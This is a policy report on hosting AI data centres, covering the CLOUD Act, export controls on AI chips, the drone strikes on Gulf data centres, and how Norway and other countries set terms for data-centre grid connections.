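The CLOUD Act is a 2018 American law that can require a provider to hand over data it holds abroad. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American prosecutors demanded them in 2013, but an appeals court ruled in 2016 that an American warrant did not cover data in Ireland. Congress then changed the law to cover data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server is.

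Under the Act, American investigators normally need a warrant to get the content of someone's files from a foreign server. A judge must first find probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. The provider can challenge the order. The Act has a special procedure for this when the customer is a foreigner abroad and complying would break the law of a country that has signed a data agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to sign one. Where there is no agreement, providers have to rely on older and less certain principles about respecting foreign law.

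Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway, recognises a foreign court's order for personal data only if an international agreement supports it. A provider could therefore face a penalty in Norway for obeying an American order and one in the United States for refusing. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive, Anton Carniaux, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he added that this had never happened.

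Data that a customer entrusts to Microsoft in Narvik falls under the Act just as it would in Virginia. If a Norwegian company rented chips directly from Nscale, its data would be harder for American investigators to obtain, but Nscale does business in Texas, which could give an American court power over it. Even a Norwegian-owned provider with an American branch might receive an order. British law also has its own rules for obtaining data from British companies such as Nscale.

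Encryption protects stored files if the customer alone holds the key, since the provider can then hand over only unreadable data. AI work is more exposed because chips normally have to decrypt data before they can process it. Some newer chips hide data from the people who run the machine, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker. The CLOUD Act covers only the disclosure of data. Other laws, such as export controls, determine whether a foreign government can make a company stop serving a country.

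### Bargaining power after construction

The best-known account of how a host country gains power over a foreign investor is the "obsolescing bargain", which the American economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company builds a mine, it can choose between countries and demand good terms. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, so the government can raise taxes or demand a share of the ownership.

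Norway did something similar in 2013, when it cut tariffs on new contracts in Gassled, its gas export pipeline network, by 90%. Investors, including foreign pension and state funds, had recently paid over 30 billion kroner for about 45% of the network. They sued, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled for the state. Norway made a milder change for data centres in 2023, when it ended their electricity tax discount.

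In the 150 MW example, the data centre's chips earn $1,472 million a year, so a month without power would cost the owner about $123 million. The power company would lose a little over $3 million in sales, and it could sell the electricity to someone else. On these figures, the owner would pay a large new charge rather than accept a long shutdown.

Unlike copper ore, which stays in the ground, a data centre's chips wear out, and the owner can install their replacements in another country. After four years, the $4 billion of chips are worth $0.8 billion on the owner's books, and the $1.2 billion building is worth $0.96 billion. The owner must soon decide whether to spend another $4 billion at the site. It can plan a move well in advance, keep the old chips running in Norway and have the new ones delivered to Sweden.

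Leaving would still be expensive, because a new building costs $60 million a year before interest, or about $46 for each MWh the site uses. If Sweden offered the same power price and a quick connection, Norway could raise its charges by up to roughly $46 per MWh before moving became cheaper than staying. The limit would be lower if the owner could sell the old building, or if the new chips needed cooling the building couldn't provide. It would be higher if no other country had 150 MW to spare.

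Research on other industries also suggests that fast-changing technology protects the company. In 1987, the political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on American manufacturers in developing countries. He found little sign that the manufacturers' position weakened over time in industries where technology kept changing, because the host countries still needed what the companies brought. AI chips and software resemble those industries much more than copper does.

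Contracts and treaties limit the host further. A public power company that has promised electricity at $30 per MWh for 12 years can't simply raise the price to $50. If Norway seized a site, section 105 of its Constitution would require full compensation. The agreement that ties Norway to the EU's single market generally forbids it from treating companies from member states worse than Norwegian ones. Of the 18 operators that Tveitdal traces to tax havens, 13 have an owner or controlling company in Luxembourg, an EU member. Norway could therefore defend a tax on all large data centres much more easily than one on foreign-owned ones. Many other host countries have signed investment treaties that let a foreign owner claim damages before an international tribunal.

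Damages can be large compared with what the host earns. In the earlier example, Norway gained $13 million a year from a site that reported most of its profit abroad. Wrongfully shutting the site down for a month would cost $123 million, more than nine times that annual gain.

The tenant may have the strongest position. Seglsten (2026) reports in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* that Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 as the main customer of Nscale's first British data centre because a lack of power had badly delayed it. In November it gave up an option to more than double its contract with Nscale in Texas, worth tens of billions of dollars. Microsoft could turn down this capacity without abandoning a building of its own. If Norway raised charges in Narvik during a fixed-price rental contract, Nscale and its largest shareholder, Aker, would bear the cost.

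A tenant's departure could also be an opportunity for the host country. Nscale would still have a building, a grid connection and perhaps thousands of used chips, but no main customer. Norwegian universities and hospitals would then have a better chance of getting cheap access to the chips than when Microsoft and others were competing for them.

### The case for hosting foreign-owned capacity

Supporters of foreign investment think a country gains control by having data centres within its borders, even if it owns none of them. A majority on a Norwegian parliamentary committee took a similar view in Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S*, responding to a proposal for state control over the number and location of data centres and for openness about their owners. The majority, from six parties including Labour and the Conservatives, considered it crucial for Norway to have access to this infrastructure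 and expertise in it.

The table compares three ways for a Norwegian hospital to run its AI systems.

| Problem | Foreign provider abroad | Foreign provider in Norway | Norwegian provider in Norway, foreign chips and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables out of Norway fail | Service stops | Service may continue | Service should continue |
| American court demands data from an American provider | Data exposed | Data exposed | Usually out of reach |
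| Provider ends the service | Service stops | Service stops | Norwegian owner decides |
| Chip or software maker ends support | Service may decline | Service may decline | Service may decline |

Local data centres can keep services running when cables to other countries are damaged, provided that the system doesn't need to contact a server abroad whenever someone logs in. Norwegian police and regulators can also enter the building, and local technicians learn to run it. These benefits matter less to a Norwegian hospital that has no right to use the chips. If thirty thousand chips in Narvik worked only for Microsoft's customers in London, they would not keep the hospital running when the cables failed.

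Keeping foreign companies out would also have drawbacks. CITP warns that the strictest European sovereignty rules would constrain Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which operate a large share of Britain's existing and planned capacity, and could slow the country's AI strategy. Foreign companies own most of Norway's large sites, so without them the country would have much less compute unless Norwegian investors took their place. It is hard to know whether they would, but Aker's investment in Nscale suggests that some have the money and the interest.

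### Domestic ownership with foreign chips

Norwegian investors have as much reason as foreign ones to rent to whoever pays most. When Aker and Nscale promised priority access, Aker expected to own half the Narvik site. Aker was also Nscale's largest shareholder when Microsoft rented the additional chips. A public owner, or a contract that reserves chips for Norwegian users, would do more for autonomy than a private Norwegian shareholder.

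Reserving chips would not be very expensive. Renting 1,000 of them around the clock costs $21 million a year at $2.40 an hour each. Buying them with their servers costs $40 million, or $8 million a year over five years. Power and a share of a building bring the annual cost to about $9 million, before staff, maintenance and interest. Buying makes sense if hospitals and universities keep the chips busy, while renting suits a need that might last only a few months. The state could also secure the same access without buying anything, by making it a condition of a grid agreement or licence.

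A state can own chips in a data centre it doesn't own. Norway's national supercomputer, Olivia, has 304 Nvidia chips and belongs to the state-owned company Sigma2. It is housed in a data centre in a former mine at Lefdal, on the west coast, and a foreign infrastructure fund bought a majority stake in that data centre. The landlord could cause problems over rent or cooling, but Sigma2 decides who uses the machine.

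Woodward and Rogoyski argue that smaller countries can realistically control inference, their data and how they use AI, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. A country can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work, and run it on its own machines. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, which take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Olivia's chips have about 30 terabytes in total, enough for several copies and the calculations.

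Such a model would be weaker than the best closed ones. In a British and American government test that simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The test shows little about how well the model would summarise patient records. Nobody can remotely delete a copy that Norway has already downloaded, but Moonshot or the Chinese government could decide not to publish the next version.

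Even a publicly owned cluster would still depend on foreign suppliers for hardware. It can keep working for years after Nvidia stops supporting it, but with growing security risks and fewer spare parts. When the chips need replacing, Norway has to buy new ones from the same few companies, whose governments can block the sale.

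## How do export controls and wars reach host countries?

American export law applies to advanced AI chips wherever they are, so the United States can restrict a data centre in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi even if no American company owns it. Since November 2026 the United States has also restricted whom such a data centre may serve. War is a more direct danger. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Persian Gulf, a region that had attracted AI companies with cheap energy.

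### Who needs a licence for American chips

Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips, but the United States claims control over the chips because their designs and the factories' equipment depend on American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sales need a licence. The table combines BIS's older rules with those of November 2026.

| Where the chips go | Does the supplier need an American licence? |
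|---|---|
| China and other countries under an American arms embargo | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kyrgyzstan and others on older restricted lists | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is American |
| Norway, Iceland, Canada and most of Europe | Only if the recipient has a Chinese parent, or the data centre will supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies |

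The conditions in the last row apply everywhere and cover companies from any arms-embargoed country. Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest potential producer of compute in Lokshin's ranking, therefore needs American permission as well as cheaper credit.

Export controls on chips apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Suppliers have needed a licence to sell to these subsidiaries since November 2023. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce a wider set of chip rules from the Biden administration, which made it unclear whether the 2023 requirement still applied. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that it did, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The issue was whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, Quartz (2026) reports. The guidance let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using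 chips they already had, but it didn't define the term, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out.

### What the November rule adds

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could still rent one abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Hangzhou could therefore train a model on chips in Johor without anyone shipping hardware to China.

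The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS will consider applications case by case. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 (90 days from 19 November) to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

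"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

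The newer B200 scores about 36,000, so 333 of them reach the limit. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, they draw half a megawatt. The owner of the illustrative 100,000-chip site could rent a third of one per cent of its chips to Chinese companies without a licence.

Splitting the work between buildings doesn't get around the rule if the operator runs them as one system, because the rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres. A customer could still rent 300 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. That might be enough to answer users' requests, but it would be a poor way to train a large model.

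The rule also applies to a change of use. If a data centre buys chips to serve European customers and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Operators must therefore find out who ultimately owns their tenants, which is difficult when a tenant rents through an intermediary. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier rentals, so some operators may be questioned about contracts they thought were lawful.

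Recommender systems, which choose what users see in online shops and on social media, are exempt. If American regulators treated TikTok as having a Chinese parent, its data centre near Hamar, Norway, could still hold any number of covered chips for recommending videos. But the data centre's owner might need a licence if TikTok used the chips to train a general AI model.

The United States has changed its chip export controls several times in two years, tightening them at some points and loosening them at others. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption against exporting chips like the H200 to China itself with case-by-case review. A host country that builds a data centre for Chinese customers therefore faces two risks over the building's intended 20-year life: a ban on serving those customers, and a relaxation that lets them buy chips at home.

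### Malaysia between American and Chinese customers

Malaysia has successfully courted both American and Chinese companies. Its data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved data-centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), or 35.2% of all approved investment (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Across all industries, about 60 billion ringgit of investment in that period came from the United States and 38 billion from China.

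Malaysia has approved 117 data centres with a maximum demand of 23,500 MW, but only 55 were operating in November, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). At full power, all 117 would use 206 TWh a year, three times what Ember expects Malaysian data centres to use in 2030.

The best-known allegation about Chinese access concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in South-east Asian data centres. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The New York Times, as cited by Tan, reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba.

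Smuggling chips into China was already illegal, but renting chips in Johor to a Chinese company was lawful under BIS's published opinions, provided the chips had reached Malaysia properly. Megaspeed denies the allegations, and Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that his government had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of American rules.

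Malaysia's position changed within two weeks. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, and that he could not see what law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres. Six days later, after BIS released its rule, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix. On 24 November, after the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, the Malaysian authorities said they would advise every data centre in the country not to host the blacklisted companies, rent them space or provide them with services.

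Malaysia had good reason to act quickly, because countries that "tolerate evasion" risk import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export system under the rule. The rule also treats Malaysian companies worse than American ones. A supplier now needs a licence to sell 5,000 advanced chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor, but only has to report the sale if the buyer is Google. A Malaysian government that wanted more domestic ownership, and therefore more autonomy, would find it harder to get the chips.

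On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States, but would not accept similar limits on investors from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His statement mainly concerned factories. A Chinese company can still build a data centre in Johor, but Malaysia can't supply it with Nvidia chips, and the American rule applies whether or not Malaysia consents.

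Chinese chips are the obvious alternative to American ones, but using them can also bring American pressure. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law. That same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system built on Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later.

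Lenders reacted even before the new rule. Banking executives said that about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped, Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, published on 13 November. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half the capacity already signed for in South-east Asia might never be built. He said operators had booked large amounts of electricity in advance, with half the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. His forecast is one person's opinion, but the banks' reaction is easy to explain, because a lender can't count on the rent from a project with half its capacity reserved for customers it may not be allowed to serve.

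Export rules can make loans more expensive for projects that still get them, even if no shipments are blocked. For the illustrative site's $4 billion of chips, raising the interest rate from 6% to 8.5% adds about $66 million a year to the repayments, as much as the site saves from cheap electricity.

Existing data centres with American customers or ordinary cloud services face less risk, and some could gain tenants from riskier competitors. The worst outcome for Johor would be to build power lines and water pipes for Chinese tenants who never arrive. American lawmakers are also pushing to add further chip controls to the annual defence bill, as Wen (2026) notes in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*.

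### Chips for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia accepted closer ties with the United States in exchange for chips. Both have needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023, partly because Washington feared China would gain access to them. G42, the Emirati technology company that planned the Kenyan data centre with Microsoft, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Huawei equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024.

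In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could grow to 5 GW. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. In return, the Emirates promised to tighten their rules against diverting technology and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. OpenAI and its partners took on the first gigawatt of the campus, called Stargate UAE.

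The licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the preliminary agreement, and enough for a site of roughly 50 MW. Both companies had to meet American security and reporting requirements.

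Supporters can point out that the Gulf states got American chips in return for these concessions. They wanted to earn money from something other than oil, and without the chips their cheap energy would have attracted few AI companies. Their state funds can also pay for sites that poorer countries could not finance.

The United States can still restrict a site's chip supply after the first delivery. A one-gigawatt site whose chips draw 1.5 kilowatts each needs about 670,000 chips. If the owner replaces them every five years, it has to buy more than 130,000 a year, and BIS can refuse or delay each licence. The November 2026 rule keeps the licence requirement for the Gulf and does not give American companies there the general exemption they have in Malaysia.

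### Drone strikes on data centres

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states with American military bases. On 1 March drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Emirates, and a third drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage and power failures, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage. Later in March, drone activity disrupted AWS services in Bahrain again.

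Cloud companies normally protect customers by dividing a region into several "availability zones", each with its own buildings and power supply. AWS has three in the Emirates, at least a few kilometres apart. If a fire or power cut stops one, services can continue in the other two. The strikes disabled two zones at once, and many services failed, including banking, payment and ride-hailing apps. AWS advised customers to restore their data from backups elsewhere and move their work out of the Middle East.

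A customer could follow this advice only if it had a recent copy of its data abroad and the law allowed it to keep one there. Many governments require banks or hospitals to store data within the country. Such rules keep the data away from foreign courts but can leave it exposed to missile attacks, because three zones in one small country offer less protection against a war than against a fire.

Ordinary property insurance generally excludes war, so owners need separate cover, which insurers can reprice or withdraw when fighting starts. The building and chips at the illustrative site cost $5.2 billion. If war cover cost 1% of that each year, the $52 million premium would cancel most of the $66 million that cheap electricity saves. At 2%, the owner would be better off buying more expensive power in a safer place.

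A host can also lose customers when its buildings are undamaged. Much of the internet traffic between the Gulf and Europe runs through cables under the Red Sea. When several broke in September 2025, probably because of a ship's anchor, Microsoft's cloud customers had longer delays. Repairs are slow even in calm waters and may be impossible in a war zone.

### Does hosting compute protect a country?

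Supporters of hosting argue that an ally will defend a country where its companies keep valuable equipment. At the illustrative site's prices, a full 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would be worth more than $170 billion, which would give the American government a strong reason to supply air defences and listen to the Emirates' requests. People make a similar argument about Taiwan, whose chip factories are supposed to give it a "silicon shield" because the rest of the world depends on them.

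The comparison with Taiwan is weak for most data centres. A leading chip factory takes years to replace, while AWS could advise its customers to move within days. The comparison is stronger for larger and more specialised sites, because a company that lost a gigawatt of chips while training a model would not find another gigawatt available. No Gulf site was that large when the war began, so the strikes do not show whether the comparison holds for such sites.

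American-owned data centres did not deter Iran from attacking. Fars, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, said the strike in Bahrain was meant to reveal how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. An attacker who believes this will treat a cloud data centre as a military target, which also endangers the civilian customers who share the building. The belief has some basis, since armed forces do use commercial cloud services, even if a particular site serves mostly banks and shops.

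However, data centres were not the reason Iran attacked the Gulf. Iran also struck airports, ports and energy plants, and it attacked Kuwait, which had no comparable AI campus. American bases had brought the region both protection and danger long before the AI boom. Hosting compute probably did more to add targets than to raise the chance of war.

Malaysia and the Emirates differed in how much influence they had over American export controls. Billions of dollars of American investment did not keep Malaysia off the list of countries that need licences, though Anwar could put his objections to President Trump in person. The Emirates won approval for large chip imports, but they also offered to finance American data centres and cut their ties with Huawei, so it's hard to know how much their own data centres contributed to the approval. In both countries, American companies gained the most secure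 access to chips.

Some countries lose more than others by joining one bloc. Malaysia loses Chinese tenants for whom it had already reserved land and power. Norway, Iceland and Canada are NATO members with few large Chinese customers to lose, and suppliers can send them chips without a licence in most cases. That makes them safer choices than the Gulf for an American or European company, and gives them a reason to ask for more in return for hosting data centres. Their remaining risk is that the United States could add any of them to its list, as it did with Singapore, a close partner.

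## What terms can a host region set?

Norway began to set special terms for data centres in November 2026, after years of treating them like any other electricity customer. On 9 November, the grid operator Statnett paused capacity reservations for new data centres until 1 August 2027 at the latest. The same day, the government said it aimed to license data centres to keep their growth controlled and beneficial to society, according to the digital ministry's press release *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (2026). Cryptocurrency miners are unlikely to get a licence, according to Norway's News in English's *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (2026).

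Some governments let ministers choose which customers get power, charge data centres more, require them to provide their own power stations, or set efficiency standards. The industry objects mainly that officials can't reliably judge which data centres benefit society and that investors will build elsewhere.

### What Norway has and has not decided

Enerdata reports that the pause covers new reservations, new applications for technical approval and pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid. Data centres that already have a reservation and the necessary approvals can still connect. The energy minister, Terje Aasland, told parliament that these data centres could add up to 900 MW during the pause (Teige, 2026, *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*). That would more than double the 800 MW now connected. Statnett is also still holding capacity for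 data centres at the front of the queue, so a factory behind them does not move up.

Statnett wants time to write technical conditions, because large AI sites can change their power use fast enough to disturb the grid. The government wants time to design the licences. In Denmark, where grid companies asked for a similar pause, Energistyrelsen's *Mulighed for midlertidigt at sætte nettilslutninger i bero* says the purpose of the pause is to get an overview and write objective, transparent criteria.

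On 3 December, five parties with 140 of the 169 seats in parliament agreed on what the government should do next. *Datasenter-forlik på Stortinget* (Sævold, 2026) reproduces the agreement. Most of it is requests for studies, so the table shows far more plans than rules.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New grid reservations for data centres | Paused until 1 August 2027 at the latest |
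| Licences | Main principles due in autumn 2027 |
| Definition of a data centre that serves society | Due in autumn 2027 |
| Technical and flexibility requirements | Under study, for introduction by 1 August 2027 |
| Duty to build, finance or free up power | Under study, for introduction during 2027 |
| Fee for large unused grid reservations | Under study, for introduction by 1 January 2028 |
| Share of compute for Norwegian users | Under study, no date |
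| National ownership of especially important sites | Under study, no date |

The agreement does not halt construction of new data centres. The Centre Party and the Christian Democrats demanded a halt in November but then backed the agreement without one (Sævold, 2026, *Fra hasteforslag om datasenterstans til forlik*). Their earlier proposal, made jointly with three left-wing and green parties, would have withheld new grid capacity until parliament had considered a government white paper on the industry (Tveitdal, 2026, *Flertall for strengere regulering av datasentre*). The full parliament votes on 11 December.

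The boldest part of the government's plan is to license existing data centres as well as new ones. Viseth (2026), in *Dette lukter det søksmål av*, a commentary in the engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, expects this to lead to lawsuits. In 2010 the state lost a Supreme Court case over retroactive changes to the taxation of shipping companies. The government promises generous transitional rules, and Viseth thinks it is counting on the industry to cooperate rather than sue. Licensing only new sites would carry less legal risk, but it would leave out the 800 MW already running and perhaps much of the capacity that developers have reserved.

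### Can officials tell which data centres serve society?

In June 2026, Aasland rejected the idea that politicians should decide which industries get power first, according to *Danmark vil sende datasentre bakerst i strømkøen* (Solberg, 2026). Digi.no's *Flere partier krever konsesjonskrav for datasentre* (2026) reports that a month later Karianne Tung, then digital minister, called licensing the wrong answer and warned that it might break the rules of the European single market. Her successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, now has to decide which data centres serve society. He says in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026) that most people would agree that a data centre running health records and the tax system does and a cryptocurrency mine does not, but he finds it hard to say where to set the limit between them.

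Reynir Jóhannesson of the data-centre trade association thinks politicians should not try to decide which data centres are important. In Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026), he accepts that everyone will call a data centre for hospitals important, but asks about telecoms, chat services and social media. One building often runs all of these, and its tenants can change every few years, so a licence based on who uses it in 2027 could be out of date by 2030.

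Denmark avoids much of this difficulty by ranking broad groups of customers. Its politicians agreed in June to replace first come, first served with four priority classes, putting critical public functions first and "certain large energy users" last, according to B.T.'s *Politisk flertal vil prioritere adgang til presset elnet* (2026). Parliament has since adopted the plan, *Denmark approves new grid connection prioritization model* (2026) reports, and it took effect on 12 October, according to ServerNews' *Дания одобрила «чрезвычайный план» для электросетей* (2026). Officials can put a hospital ahead of a very large data centre with some confidence, but they need much finer judgement to choose between two data centres, as a Norwegian licence may require.

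Danish law also defines what counts as a data centre that serves society, and Norway is considering doing the same. A definition makes decisions more predictable, but not necessarily right. The Danish minister, Samira Nawa, said in B.T.'s *Regeringen vil med akutplan skubbe datacentre bag i køen på elnettet* (2026) that "foreign" data centres would have to go to the back of the queue for the electricity grid, though one of them may well hold a Danish hospital's records.

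Officials also need to know who the owners and customers are. In late 2025 the Socialist Left Party proposed licences that would have required data centres to disclose both. Tung replied, in a letter printed in Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)* (2026), that companies must already document their ultimate owners under another law. Tung also argued that a public list of customers would reveal business secrets and could make a data centre a target for spies or saboteurs. In February 2026 only the Socialist Left, the Red Party and the Greens supported the proposal in committee.

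The December agreement partly addresses the security objection. It proposes that data centres report their owners, subcontractors, customers and use of compute to the relevant authorities, not to the public. The authorities could then see that a foreign cloud company rents most of a building, but they would still depend on that company to tell them who its customers are and what the chips are used for.

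### Ministers choose in Québec

In February 2023, Québec passed a law that lets the minister ration electricity to industry. New industrial supplies of 5 MW or more now need the minister's permission, whereas Hydro-Québec previously had to supply almost any customer that wanted less than 50 MW. The minister considers the effect on the grid, the benefit to the province's economy, the social and environmental consequences, and the government's priorities.

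Québec needs such a rule because its electricity is cheap. Large industrial customers pay a regulated rate of around five or six Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, while an AI company could pay many times as much. At the regulated rate, far more companies want power than the province can supply, and if the minister didn't choose between them, the power would go to whoever applied first. In the first round, in November 2023, eleven projects shared 956 MW, although companies had asked for more than 20,000 MW.

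The largest block, 354 MW, went to a battery factory planned by the Swedish company Northvolt. Northvolt went bankrupt in Sweden in March 2025, and Québec withdrew its support for the factory that September. The failed project had received more than a third of the first round's power, which is good evidence for the industry's view that officials pick badly. But private investors had also put billions into Northvolt, and a first-come queue could have given it the same power. Québec can offer the unused block to another company. The more lasting harm is to the applicants it turned down in 2023, some of which may have built elsewhere.

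Ministerial choice suits a host that has cheap public power and wants to decide which industries it supports. It is also the instrument most exposed to lobbying, because permission to buy electricity below its market value is valuable. Each $10 per MWh below the market price would save the 150 MW site in the earlier examples $13 million a year. An auction would bring that money to the province, but data centres would probably outbid the factories the minister wants.

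### A fee for holding a place

A host region can charge a queue fee without judging a project's social benefit. Suppose Norway charged a deposit of $50,000 per MW and returned it once the data centre opened. A company building the 150 MW site would pay $7.5 million, about 0.14% of what it spends on the building and chips. A developer that reserved that much capacity in five places to build in one would lose four deposits, or $30 million.

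Norway's employers' federation, NHO, thinks this would work much faster than licences. Its electrical contractors' branch checked the data-centre applications against company registers and accounts. Companies without employees want 75% of the capacity applied for, Strandskog writes, and companies that have built before want only 30%. Since July 2026 Statnett has also had a maturity test, which checks how far a project has come, for customers that want at least 100 MW. Thirty such cases make up over 70% of the data-centre queue, so Statnett could clear most of the queue by examining them.

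Large developers often set up a separate company for each site, so a company's lack of employees is not strong evidence of speculation. The deposit avoids this problem because a serious parent company will pay it. Jóhannesson, who opposes licensing, says that Poland cut its queue by 90% in a few months this year by asking applicants for money. That figure doesn't show how many of the projects that left would have been built.

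Even a queue fee that removed every project that would never have used electricity would leave Norway short of power. By Strandskog's count, about two thirds of the capacity that data centres have already reserved belongs to projects with well-documented plans. Those projects hold some 2,800 MW and would use 17 TWh a year at 70% of capacity, which is more than the country's whole surplus of about 15 TWh in a year of typical weather. The dispute in Norway is largely about projects that will use electricity, and a fee would not remove those.

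Wealthy companies support the idea. Teige reports that Microsoft told parliament it favours a fee, deposit or bank guarantee that developers lose if they miss agreed deadlines. Abelia, the technology employers' association, warns that a badly written rule would make companies pay for delays caused by the grid company. A deposit is also harder for a hydrogen plant or a fish processor to afford than for an AI company, so a fee that applies to every industry could leave data centres with a larger share of the grid queue.

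### Making data centres bring their own power

Ireland requires new data centres to provide power plants or storage, on site or nearby, that can supply as much power as they want to draw from the grid. Its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, adopted this policy in December 2025. The equipment must also take part in the wholesale market, so it can help other customers when supply is tight. Within about six years, new Irish renewable projects must cover at least 80% of each data centre's yearly electricity use.

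A gas plant or large battery covers demand on a cold, windless evening, while renewable projects reduce the fuel burned over the year. For a 100 MW data centre running at full power, the 80% renewable requirement is about 700,000 MWh a year. Generating that would take about 270 MW of wind farms producing 30% of their capacity on average. For years before the policy, hardly anyone could connect a new data centre around Dublin. The policy is too recent to show how many companies will accept its conditions.

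Ireland's rule largely avoids the problem of ranking benefit, because an engineer can check whether a plant exists. It is also affordable. At an assumed $1.2 million per MW, 150 MW of gas plant costs $180 million, less than 4% of what the illustrative site spends on its building and chips. The main obstacle is the wait for gas turbines, which Viseth puts at six to eight years and attributes to the data-centre boom. Batteries arrive sooner but run down within hours.

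In Norway, the five parties want data centres to build or finance new generation, or free up power by helping other users save it. Teige cites a Menon estimate that higher data-centre demand could raise Norwegian power prices by 5–11 øre per kilowatt-hour in 2035 if generation does not grow. A home using 16,000 kWh a year would then pay 800–1,760 kroner more annually. Microsoft and the developer Bulk reply that new plants take so long to build that the condition would amount to a ban. Statkraft, the state-owned power company, thinks long-term purchase contracts can get new plants built. If a data centre signed such a contract before the plant was built, it could open before the plant did, but everyone would have to share the existing supply for a few years.

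### Higher charges in Thailand, efficiency rules in Germany

Thailand's 2026 package for data centres combines higher tariffs, grid guarantees and scrutiny of water use with wider access to renewable power, according to Eco-Business' *Thailand tightens data centre rules as AI boom strains power grid*. A higher tariff makes data centres contribute to costs that other customers would otherwise bear. A guarantee protects those customers if a data centre is never built or uses much less power than it ordered.

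In the earlier example, a region borrowed $60 million to prepare for a data centre, but the site ran at 20% of capacity and the region had to find $3.2 million a year for the repayments. If the developer had guaranteed the repayments, the developer would have owed that $3.2 million instead. The five Norwegian parties likewise want new large customers to pay more of the grid costs they cause.

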